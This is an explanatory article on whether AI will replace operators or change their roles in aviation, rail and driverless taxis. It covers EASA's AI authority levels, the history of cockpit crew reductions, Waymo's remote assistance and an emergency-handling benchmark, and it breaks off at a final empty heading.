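# Human-machine teaming in safety-critical work: will AI replace operators or change their roles?

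## What is the difference between replacing an operator and changing the operator's role?

Human-machine teaming is the study and design of work in which people and automated systems depend on each other to do one job. Much of the research concerns safety-critical work, where a failure can kill or seriously injure people. Operators are the people who run or supervise the systems used in this work in real time, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and train drivers. They have worked alongside automation for about a century. Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, derives its behaviour from examples instead, and it has made automation practical for tasks that hand-written rules handled badly, such as interpreting images and speech.

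Many people in these fields expect AI to change operators' roles more often than it replaces operators. Testing that prediction requires a careful definition of "replace", because the word covers several different events.

### Five things that can happen to a job

The smallest change is task automation, in which a machine does something that a person used to do, such as holding an aircraft at a set altitude. The pilot keeps the job but has one less thing to do by hand. If enough tasks are automated, the operator's role changes, which means the position remains but the person in it does different work, typically supervising a machine instead of controlling the vehicle directly. Replacement, in the strict sense, means removing the position, so that no person does that job for that vehicle or system. When employers have removed the position nearly everywhere, the occupation disappears and nobody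 trains for it any more, as happened to the radio operator when airline crews shrank.

A fifth outcome is relocation, in which an operator leaves one place and related work appears in another, often a remote centre. The effect on jobs is easy to miscount. If a company takes the drivers out of ten vehicles and hires one person to watch all ten from a control room, it cuts ten driving positions and adds one supervising position, a net loss of nine. It would be true both that a human is still in charge and that the drivers have lost their jobs.

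Replacing an operator doesn't necessarily take more automation than changing the operator's role. An airline could remove a position while automating very little, by giving its tasks to the remaining staff. A machine can also take over most of the tasks in a job without any position being eliminated. The number of automated tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether jobs will be lost or kept.

New kinds of vehicle are hard to classify as either replacing an operator or changing the operator's role. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, writing in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), suggests that air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot on board who makes or supervises every decision. No pilot ever flew an air taxi designed that way, so it does not remove one from the cockpit, but it may carry passengers whom a pilot would otherwise have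 carried.

Researchers often use broader categories. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, distinguish substitution (AI replaces people), augmentation (each enhances the other) and assemblage (the two work as one integrated unit). Their term "substitution" doesn't specify whether the machine has taken over a task, a position or an occupation, though a controller would mainly want to know which.

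### Dividing the work: Fitts's list

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. The classic text on it is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, computing, and doing many things at once. The natural design rule is to give each task to whichever does it better.

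Some entries on the list have held up better than others. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) points out that the list left most of the demanding mental work to people, including pattern recognition and the interpretation of noisy data, and that the boundary between human and machine work has since shifted or at least blurred. Pattern recognition is now one of the things machine learning does best.

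Updating the entries wouldn't fix the design rule, though. If ability alone decides who does each task, every improvement in machines takes something away from the operator, who is left with whatever nobody has managed to automate. The remaining tasks may not form a job that a person can do well. The list also makes it easy for designers to hand over whole tasks, even though a task such as "avoid the other aircraft" involves seeing, judging, choosing and steering, and a machine could do some of these and not others.

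### Four stages, each with its own setting

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens took tasks apart in this way in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided the work into four stages, modelled on how people process information:

- acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data;
- analysing it, which includes holding it in memory and drawing inferences, such as where an aircraft will be in a minute;
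- deciding, which means selecting among alternatives;
- acting, which means carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each of the four stages to a different degree, from low to high. A weather radar automates much of the information acquisition but leaves the decision and the action to the crew. An ordinary autopilot automates most of the action, while the crew chooses the altitude to hold.

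For the decision stage, the three researchers used a ten-point scale. At point 1 the machine offers no help. At point 4 it suggests a single option, at 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before it acts. At point 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at 10 it acts without regard to the person. The researchers wanted designers to choose a setting by looking first at the effects on the operator, including workload, loss of skill and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next), and then at reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This departed from the 1951 rule, because a machine's being good at a task was no longer enough reason to assign it the task.

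### EASA's AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used this model as the starting point for its own classification. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorted machine-learning systems by how authority is divided between the system and the "end user", meaning the pilot, controller or other person who works with it. Authority here means only the ability to make a decision without the other party's approval.

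| Level | EASA's name | Who decides | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The person, with better information | The person has full authority |
| 1B | Human assistance | The person, with options from the machine | The person has full authority |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | The person, or the machine under the person's direction | The person, at every decision and action |
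| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | The person and the machine, each for some decisions | The person, at every action |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | The machine | The person, after an alert, where safety requires it |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | The machine | Nobody |

The difference between levels 2A and 2B is subtle because the person can intervene and remains accountable for the operation at both. At 2A, the designers fix the division of tasks beforehand, and the person can cross-check every decision. At 2B, the machine makes some decisions relatively independently, and the person and machine can redivide the tasks as they work.

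The agency has since extended the scheme without restructuring it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) lists four broad levels, including a new Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct user and no link to a decision. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance up to Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial commentary on that draft, reports that levels 1A to 3B are unchanged. It also describes a new idea called delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system imitates a watchful human supervisor. If the agency keeps this idea, "nobody" in the bottom row of the table will still be accurate for people, but another machine may have the power to intervene.

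None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed its first formal rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* was published. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first proposal as preparation for Levels 1 and 2, so the rules lag behind the guidance on the most autonomous systems.

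EASA's AI levels measure authority, so a level alone doesn't show how many people an operation employs. EASA illustrates Level 2B with a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, where the remaining pilot collaborates with the machine and a human position is gone. Its example of the higher Level 3A is one operator who supervises a fleet of drones and terminates a flight on an alert, which looks more like relocating the operator than removing one. The levels also don't measure how bad a failure would be, which EASA grades separately. The 2024 scheme covers only systems that contain machine learning, so a conventional autopilot that flies an airliner for hours has no AI level.

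### One collision course, two schemes

Two airliners flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, close at 900 knots. When they are 10 nautical miles apart, they have 40 seconds before they meet. Airliners already carry conventional equipment that shows nearby traffic and tells the crew to climb or descend. Developers are also working out how a machine-learning version might be approved. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, uses collision avoidance as its demonstration case.

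Suppose first that the machine only shows the traffic. It acquires the other aircraft's position, and if it also works out the 40 seconds, it does part of the analysis. The pilot chooses and flies the manoeuvre. EASA classifies this as Level 1A.

When the machine advises a climb, it enters the decision stage, but the pilot still carries out the entire action. If it offers only one manoeuvre, it is at point 4 on the ten-point scale. Under EASA's classification, this is Level 1B. Offering a single suggestion doesn't raise the level, because EASA counts even the choice between validating and amending a proposal as a decision by the person.

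Once the machine flies the climb itself, the two schemes diverge. In the four-stage model the action setting is now high, and the decision setting could be 5, 6, 7 or more. In EASA's scheme the same climb can fall under any of four levels:

- 2A, if the pilot approves the climb and the machine carries it out, or if the machine starts the climb under a pilot who can check and cancel each step.
- 2B, if the machine decides on the climb in relative independence, leaves the radio to the pilot, and redivides the tasks with the pilot when a third aircraft appears.
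- 3A, if a supervisor on the ground receives an alert and can override only where safety requires it.
- 3B, if no person is involved.

The aircraft follows the same path in every case and only the authority differs, but 40 seconds is little time to use it. If the machine waits until 15 seconds remain, a pilot who has to notice, understand and judge the climb may not have time to override it. EASA warns more generally in its 2026 paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities check whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

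A system that shows a pilot nearby traffic or advises a climb automates tasks, and one that flies the climb begins to change the pilot's role from controlling the aircraft to supervising the system. Eliminating a pilot's position takes a separate decision about the crew, which somebody may justify by pointing to the system.

### Teammate or tool?

EASA calls Level 2 "teaming", which is a contentious term. A team is usually defined as a group whose members work interdependently towards a shared goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) distinguish a teammate from a "mere tool" by two features. The first is interdependence, meaning that each member's results depend on what the others do. The second is life span, meaning that people form the team on purpose and it lasts for more than one interaction. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*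 places the threshold for teaming between Levels 2A and 2B, where the machine begins to take initiative and negotiate. In January 2025 it found no AI-based system in civil aviation that did this.

In practice, researchers use the term "human-AI teaming" loosely. Hughes and Habli read 252 papers in full and set aside 111 that used it only for the performance of some system containing people and AI, without describing the set-up further. The 53 experimental papers they finally analysed covered five distinct kinds of team. In one, a person and an AI controlled entry to a building by face recognition, while in another, two people and an AI carried out an aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one kind of team apply to another, which is a reason to doubt general claims that "human-AI teams" do well or badly.

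The label can also make a system sound more collaborative than it is. Pham and colleagues want air traffic controllers and AI to form an "integrated unit", closer than a team. Yet in their example, the AI proposes a new route and the controller accepts, rejects or modifies it. That is Level 1B, or 2A if the AI then implements the route.

The objection to "teammate" is that the word misdescribes software. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports one version of this objection, that AI is "just more automation" supporting the operator. The preprint argues that this description fails at Level 2B, but it also insists that current systems contain no understanding, mind or thought, and warns that a fluent language model can feel like a person to its user. EASA similarly uses "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but holds that an AI system has only a "situation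 representation". An operator who takes "teammate" literally may expect the machine to notice trouble as a colleague would. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) instead describes humans as "handlers" of opaque systems, and compares trust between people with trust in animals and in machines.

The objection is persuasive against the idea of software as a colleague, but less so against the narrower claim that a pilot and a machine depend on each other to avoid a collision. That claim is already true at Level 1B and doesn't require the machine to have a mind.

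For pilots, the sharper dispute is about authority. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could grant AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. Taken literally, that excludes Level 2B and everything above it. Regulators instead start from an equivalent level of safety, which means that a new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. For AI, EASA says the risk to people, property or critical infrastructure should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. That comparison doesn't include crew size, so an applicant could in principle pass with fewer people on board, or none.

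## Where has automation removed operators, and where has it moved them?

Airliner cockpits are a well-documented case of operators losing their positions while their industry grew. Frow recalls in *Flight deck changes over 50 years* that in 1958 a long-haul DC-7 of the British airline BOAC carried six people at the front: a captain, a first officer, a relief first officer, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Not counting the relief pilot, those were five jobs, and a new airliner has only two of them, captain and first officer. The flight engineer, navigator and radio operator were replaced in the strict sense.

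### From five jobs to two

Airliner cockpit crews grew before they shrank. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the American argument over crew size back to 1931, when most airliners flew with a single pilot. Two pilots became usual from 1933. Pan American added a flight engineer to its flying boats in 1935, and in 1948 US regulators required one on every transport aircraft with a certified take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, using weight as a rough measure of complexity. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule for newer designs and began to judge crew size by workload, so a manufacturer could remove the engineer from a large aircraft by redesigning the cockpit.

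By then radio operators were already disappearing. On the DC-4s of the American cargo airline Seaboard, the operator exchanged Morse code with distant ground stations through a wire aerial about 50 feet long that trailed behind the aircraft. In the early 1950s new long-range sets let the pilots talk to those stations by voice, and Seaboard eliminated its radio operators, according to *History of Trans-Oceanic Navigation and Communication at Seaboard*. The new sets did only part of the operator's job, but they made the rest easy enough to do while flying, so much of the work moved to the pilots.

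The navigator's work moved to the pilots too, and then machines took over most of it. BOAC first replaced its specialist navigators with "pilot navigators", whom the specialists initially trained. Fixing a position from three stars took more than ten minutes of calculation, followed by three sextant sightings of two minutes each, two minutes apart. Frow writes that by the time the navigator had plotted the position, it was fifteen minutes out of date, during which an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles.

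Doppler radar then automated part of the calculation. It measures the aircraft's forward speed and sideways drift from radar beams reflected off the surface, and the crew uses these measurements to work out how far the aircraft has travelled from its last known position. The FAA approved the system in 1961, on condition that airlines trained their pilots and changed their procedures, and Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Pan Am Decides to Install Inertial Navigation Capability on Its Jet Fleet* treats that approval as the first step in eliminating the navigator's job. Inertial navigation automated more of the calculation. Gyroscopes and accelerometers sense changes in the aircraft's motion, and a computer adds these up to calculate its position from a known starting point, without any outside signal. Pan Am's Boeing 747s carried three sets, each accurate to a few tenths of a mile over several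 thousand miles. The crew still had to enter the starting position and the route.

The flight engineer lasted longest. Lothrop explains in *Plumbers in the Sky* (2015) that the engineer ran the fuel, hydraulic, electrical, pressurisation and air-conditioning systems from a panel behind the pilots, inspected the aircraft before departure and calculated its performance. Processors in a bay beneath the cockpit now do most of the systems work, and the remaining controls are within the pilots' reach. Engineers also monitored the pilots, which is easy to leave off a list of tasks. Their seat was set back far enough to give them a good view of what both pilots were doing, and Frow remembers several occasions when an engineer's intervention "saved the day".

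For over a decade, some airlines flew the Boeing 737 with three people while others flew it with two, so the aircraft's level of automation did not determine the size of its crew. The FAA certified the 737 for two people in 1967, but after a dispute with its pilots, United Airlines had to fly it with three. In 1971 a federal arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two, citing Hawaii's light traffic and fair weather, but endorsed three for other 737 operations in the United States. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that United kept its third crew member until 1981.

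### What the 1981 task force found

The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a longer version of an existing two-person jet, which the FAA certified for a crew of two in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected. *For the record (4)* (1981), in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that President Reagan appointed a three-member panel after an agreement averted a pilots' walkout. The panel, made up of a former head of the FAA, the chief of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre and an Air Force general, had 120 days to do its work.

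In July 1981 McLucas and colleagues concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They concluded the same about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which had not yet entered service, provided those aircraft passed certification.

Both sides had presented accident studies, but the panel found fault with most of them, so it compiled its own set of 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

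| US passenger jet accidents, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look safer in every row except the last, where three-person crews do. That row differs because the two-person aircraft flew shorter flights. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives an average flight of about 0.9 hours for them and 1.8 hours for the three-person aircraft. Most accidents happen near airports, so the panel considered departures the better measure. Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which have little to do with cockpit crew size.

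Some evidence, however, favored three-person crews. In a voluntary reporting scheme, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews did. The third crew member was the first to see the other aircraft in 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had noticed in time to take evasive action. The panel declined to base a conclusion on these reports because they were unverified and did not record crew size directly.

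The panel called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" after more than 19 million departures with two-person crews. This is good evidence against a large benefit from the third crew member, but weaker evidence that there was no benefit, because there were only 74 crew-related accidents, the two groups flew different aircraft on different routes, and the accident investigators had never considered crew size as a cause. The panel's practical argument was probably stronger than its statistics. It reasoned that if crews were failing to notice other aircraft and being interrupted, then collision-avoidance equipment and fewer interruptions would help crews of any size more than another crew member would.

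The panel also agreed with ALPA that new technology would probably change the pilot's role significantly over the following 20 years. The DC-9-80's flight guidance system reduced pilots' manual tasks, but two pilots who flew the aircraft testified that the system still needed monitoring. So the same redesign removed the engineer and changed the pilot's role.

In 1981 the Monitor called the panel's finding a blow to ALPA, but the union now draws on this history in its campaign against flying airliners with one pilot. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* presents the two-person crew as a concept adopted after rigorous testing had proved it safe.

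### What happened to the flight engineers

The first flight engineers to lose their seats were replaced by pilots, not machines. Airlines had usually recruited flight engineers from among their mechanics. In the early 1960s the airlines and the pilots' union, ALPA, pushed to fill the seat with pilots trained as engineers, and the mechanics went on strike, according to AviationPros' *So You Want To Be A Flight Engineer?*. A federal board decided one such dispute in the pilots' favour in 1961. The position, its instrument panel and its tasks all stayed the same.

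When airlines eliminated the flight engineer's position, what happened to each engineer depended largely on seniority and on whether the engineer was also a pilot. Airlines had already retired most of their aircraft with three-person cockpits before the attacks of September 2001, and they parked many of the rest within months. According to Lothrop, pilots in the United States who were working as engineers became first officers if they had enough seniority. Airlines laid off the junior ones, who waited about ten years on average to be recalled. Pilots over 60 who had been working as engineers had to retire, as did career engineers without a pilot's qualification. Frow writes that the job effectively ended at his airline when it grounded its three-person 747s after the attacks, and he gives cost as the reason.

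*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) argues that past crew reductions succeeded because airlines phased them in, demonstrated backup systems, won the agreement of unions and regulators, and provided retraining that the unions supported. "Succeeded" is a fair description of safety but much too kind about what happened to the engineers. The change was gradual, with twenty years between the task force and the last large layoffs. But the agreement often came after strikes, arbitration and a presidential inquiry, and retraining did little for a 55-year-old mechanic who had never been a pilot.

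### More pilots, with fewer people in each cockpit

The number of cockpit jobs is roughly the number of crew needed per flight multiplied by the amount of flying. If crews shrink from three people to two, flying has to increase by 50% to keep the number of jobs the same, and if they shrink from five to two, it has to increase by 150%.

US airlines carried 172 million passengers in 1970 and 741 million in 2006, according to *Air Transportation*. In *Employment Requirements and Changing Occupational Structure in Civil Aviation*, a study for the US Department of Labor, Luskin (1964) expected the growth in airline flight jobs up to 1970 to come only from cabin crew. But the main US airlines employed 17,971 pilots, copilots, flight engineers and navigators in 1962 and 30,956 in 1967, a rise of 72%, according to the US Manpower Administration.

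Employment continued to grow after the flight engineers had gone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 75,810 airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers in figures it published in 2007, and 99,300 in May 2024. The bureau's *Airline and Commercial Pilots* projects a further 4% growth by 2034.

Cutting the crew probably still eliminated some jobs. If today's flights all carried a third person in the cockpit, the United States would have up to 50,000 more cockpit jobs. The true figure must be lower, because a bigger crew would raise ticket prices and so reduce the number of flights. Total cockpit employment grew because the rise in demand for flights more than offset the cuts. In a sector with flat demand, similar cuts would have reduced total employment.

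Employment figures also lag behind the decisions that shape them. *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* (Carter, 1988) records 36,869 people holding active US flight engineer certificates in 1979 and 49,328 in 1987, six years after the task force had cleared the way for aircraft without engineers. These figures count certificates rather than jobs, and many holders were pilots. Even so, the increase was a very poor guide to engineers' prospects, because the old aircraft were still flying and only the new designs had eliminated the position.

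### What became of the occupations of 1950

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) examined what had become of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. Many had disappeared, but Bessen attributed only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the lift operator. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that falling demand eliminated 32 others, such as boarding-house keepers, and technological obsolescence eliminated five, such as telegraph operators.

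Like train drivers, lift operators moved passengers along a fixed track, and a mistake could injure someone. Automatic lifts existed by 1900, but Americans took about 50 years to become comfortable riding in them.

Lifts lost their operators while aircraft kept their pilots, and Bessen's explanation is that automation was complete in lifts but only partial in aircraft. In the 19th century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it. With 2% of the labour left per yard, output had to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers at work, and it grew by more than that. Growth in the number of lifts could not preserve operators' jobs in the same way, because the new lifts needed no operators either.

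Bessen's count of vanished occupations can hide large job losses, because an occupation stays on the list however small it becomes. Telephone operators, for example, survived the period in far smaller numbers. Typesetters lost work to graphic designers, who could now lay out pages themselves on a computer. Bessen treats this as one occupation substituting for another, though the effect on typesetters would have been much the same as automation.

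A census category can also hide the disappearance of a position. The 1950 census listed "airplane pilots and navigators" as a single occupation, so airlines could remove every navigator without the occupation disappearing from the list. Current US figures also count airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers together. Some of Bessen's classifications are debatable as well. Bessen counts the telegraph operator's job as lost to obsolescence because customers switched to other ways of sending messages, but new technology still ended the job.

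The count is most useful as a check on forecasts of complete automation. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine-learning specialists, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers. None of the 37 had been completely automated when Bessen wrote three years later. Bessen later said in Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* that whole-job automation "tends to be a very unrealistic picture" of both technology and jobs. But three years is a short test, and the census comparison stops in 2010, before modern machine learning.

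### The radiologist forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals went on training radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that US diagnostic radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Steve Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* in The New York Times. Hinton told Lohr that his 2016 remark had been too broad, that he had been talking about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

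Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If software halved the reading time and nothing else changed, each radiologist would save 18% of the working day, and a rise of about 22% in demand would absorb the whole saving. Radiology is therefore a case of role change so far, and total employment in the field grew. Hinton's forecast was wrong about jobs, even where software became good at the task he had in mind, because it did not separate the task from the occupation, as Bessen does.

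Radiologists rarely have to act within seconds, so they are an imperfect guide to pilots and drivers. Trains and taxis are closer.

### Trains without drivers

On a driverless metro, computers control the speed and the stops, and staff in a control centre watch the whole line. Some systems still keep a person on each train. London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, has run automatically since it opened in 1987, but every train carries an attendant who looks after the doors and passengers and can drive if the automation fails. On other systems, such as the Copenhagen Metro, trains can run with no staff on board.

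Running metro trains without staff on board can cut a line's total staff by an estimated 30% to 70%, according to *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015). The railway saves less on wages if it pays the remaining staff more. The remaining and new jobs are in control rooms, in maintenance, and among roving staff who help passengers and deal with stranded trains.

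The estimate implies that a line that needed 100 people when its trains had drivers would need 30 to 70 with unattended trains. The range is wide partly because a city can either move its former drivers to the platforms or do without them.

Most driverless lines opened without drivers, so no driver lost a position on them, although cities hired fewer people than conventional lines would have needed. Converting a working line, as Paris did with Metro Line 1, is harder on employees because drivers already hold the jobs. Unlike most other services, a metro owns its track, keeps other traffic off it, and can usually make a train safe by stopping it. Road vehicles lack the first two advantages.

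### Waymo and its remote staff

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By November 2026 the taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week.

People still help the cars remotely, but they don't drive them. In a 2024 account, Waymo compares this help, which it calls fleet response, to phoning a friend. When a car can't determine whether cones close a lane, for example, it sends a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera feeds and answers, or proposes a path. The car's software then decides whether to use the advice and continues to control the steering and brakes. In the four-stage model of automation, the human contributes mostly to the analysis and sometimes to the decision, while the machine always carries out the action. The worker has far less authority than an aircraft's remote pilot.

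Remote assistance lets a small staff cover a large fleet. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any one time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the workers were in the Philippines, so some of the work had moved to another continent as well as out of the vehicle. The number of machines one person can look after, known as fan-out, depends on how often each machine needs help and for how long.

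The ratio understates the labour. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40-hour weeks. The cars also need people to clean, charge and repair them, and to fetch them when they get stuck. A conventional taxi needs most of this work too, but its driver often does it unpaid between fares.

Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). That is well beyond an equivalent level of safety. The analysis is the company's own, and its result depends on how well the human benchmark matches the streets where the cars drive, but the benchmark would have to be very wrong to erase a gap of that size.

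On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

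Driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still be banned from freeways, because the average mostly reflects ordinary situations over hundreds of millions of miles. Human drivers also enter closed roads by mistake, but they do so one at a time and for different reasons, whereas cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Remote help works best when the car detects a problem, and a car that misclassifies a closed road as open may not request help.

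As with pilotless air taxis, any job losses from Waymo's service fall on people who would otherwise have carried the same passengers. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, half a million weekly rides would take about 6,250 drivers. This is an upper estimate of the work displaced at that assumed pace, because some of those rides would not have happened without Waymo. Public figures on taxi and ride-hailing drivers don't isolate Waymo's effect.

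Labour per car has clearly fallen, and part of what remains has moved to remote centres and depots. Growth in aviation made up for the cut in crews from three to two, which required flying to increase by only half. At one remote worker for every 43 cars, the number of cars in service would have to grow 43-fold before remote assistance employed as many people as driving had. Depot jobs would reduce the growth needed, but growth on the scale of aviation's would still fall far short.

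## Which arguments for keeping a person hold as AI improves?

One argument for replacing operators is that they make mistakes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, put US road deaths at about 32,000 a year and attributed more than 90% of crashes to human error. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, none of which affects a computer. In aviation, Wilson (2016) attributes most accidents historically to pilots' actions, and most of those to inadvertent errors caused by normal human physical and mental limits. Training can reduce these errors but doesn't remove the limits that cause them.

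Software has other advantages. When engineers find a fault in a driving program, they can correct it in every car, whereas each new driver must learn the same lesson separately. Automation could also keep vehicles moving when companies can't find enough staff, and it gets cheaper while wages tend to rise. Waiting for better evidence also puts lives at risk. If driverless cars did all the driving in the United States and cut road deaths by a fifth, each year of delay would mean about 6,500 more deaths.

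The error statistics are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out the accidents that operators prevent. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA study, compares this omission to a wartime mistake. Allied analysts wanted to armour bombers where returning aircraft had bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Investigators likewise study the flights that went wrong. Human error may contribute to as many as 80% of accidents, but crews also deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, according to a working group cited in the study.

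The airline association IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million flights and 51 accidents in 2025. If the 20% figure held worldwide, crews dealt with malfunctions on about 7.7 million of those flights. Many malfunctions are trivial, and software could handle some of the others, so crews averted fewer than 7.7 million accidents. But a machine that never made a pilot's mistakes could still be more dangerous than a pilot if it mishandled even a small fraction of the malfunctions.

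### Unforeseen situations

The most familiar argument for keeping a person is that vehicles sometimes meet situations their designers did not foresee, and only people can work out what to do in them. If both premises are true, removing the person leaves nobody who can handle those situations.

Qantas Flight 32 is a standard example. In 2010 an engine exploded on an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people from Singapore to Sydney. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the debris damaged fuel tanks and cut hundreds of cables, and that the sensor readings became nonsense. The cockpit automation then produced a stream of advice, some of it dangerous, such as moving fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored the bad advice and landed safely. Lutat, a Boeing 777 captain, writes in *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for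 Work* that crews deal with failures and rare emergencies "all the time".

But Flight 32 is mainly evidence about the rule-based automation of 2010. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, aren't limited to cases their designers foresaw. One might well have advised against pumping fuel into a leaking tank.

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such models in simulated emergencies in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44-180. Each model acted as the pilot who monitors the instruments and works the switches while a colleague flies. It had to rely on its general knowledge and the aircraft's responses, without a checklist or the emergency procedures from the aircraft's handbook. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal and never broke a safety rule. Breaking a rule meant failure even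 if the model later corrected the mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of runs.

Across the twelve models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical outcomes but left some other required item undone. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its runs.

The pattern of failures is more worrying than their number. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task three times and succeeded every time on 53% of them. If its failures had been spread evenly across the tasks, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 38% (0.726 cubed), so the failures must have been concentrated in particular emergencies. Yuan and colleagues also found different models giving the same mistaken reasons, which were plausible in general but wrong for that aircraft. As with Waymo's cars, every aircraft running the same model would share its weaknesses.

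The test dates from August 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. It was harder than real work because the models had no checklists, which real crews have and an approved assistant surely would too. But it was also easier, because the handbook contained a correct response to every emergency, which let the researchers grade the answers. A benchmark of this kind can't fully measure the ability to handle unforeseen emergencies, which is central to the argument, because they have no predetermined correct response to grade against.

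The premise that only people can improvise therefore depends on the state of technology, and it is much weaker than in 2010. For now, certification protects operators from replacement more than any special talent for improvising does. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA expects the developers of a complex system to identify all its requirements, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This favours narrow systems. A general-purpose model would be useful in an unforeseen emergency because it can do things that nobody specified, which also makes it hard to certify.

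### Proof of safety

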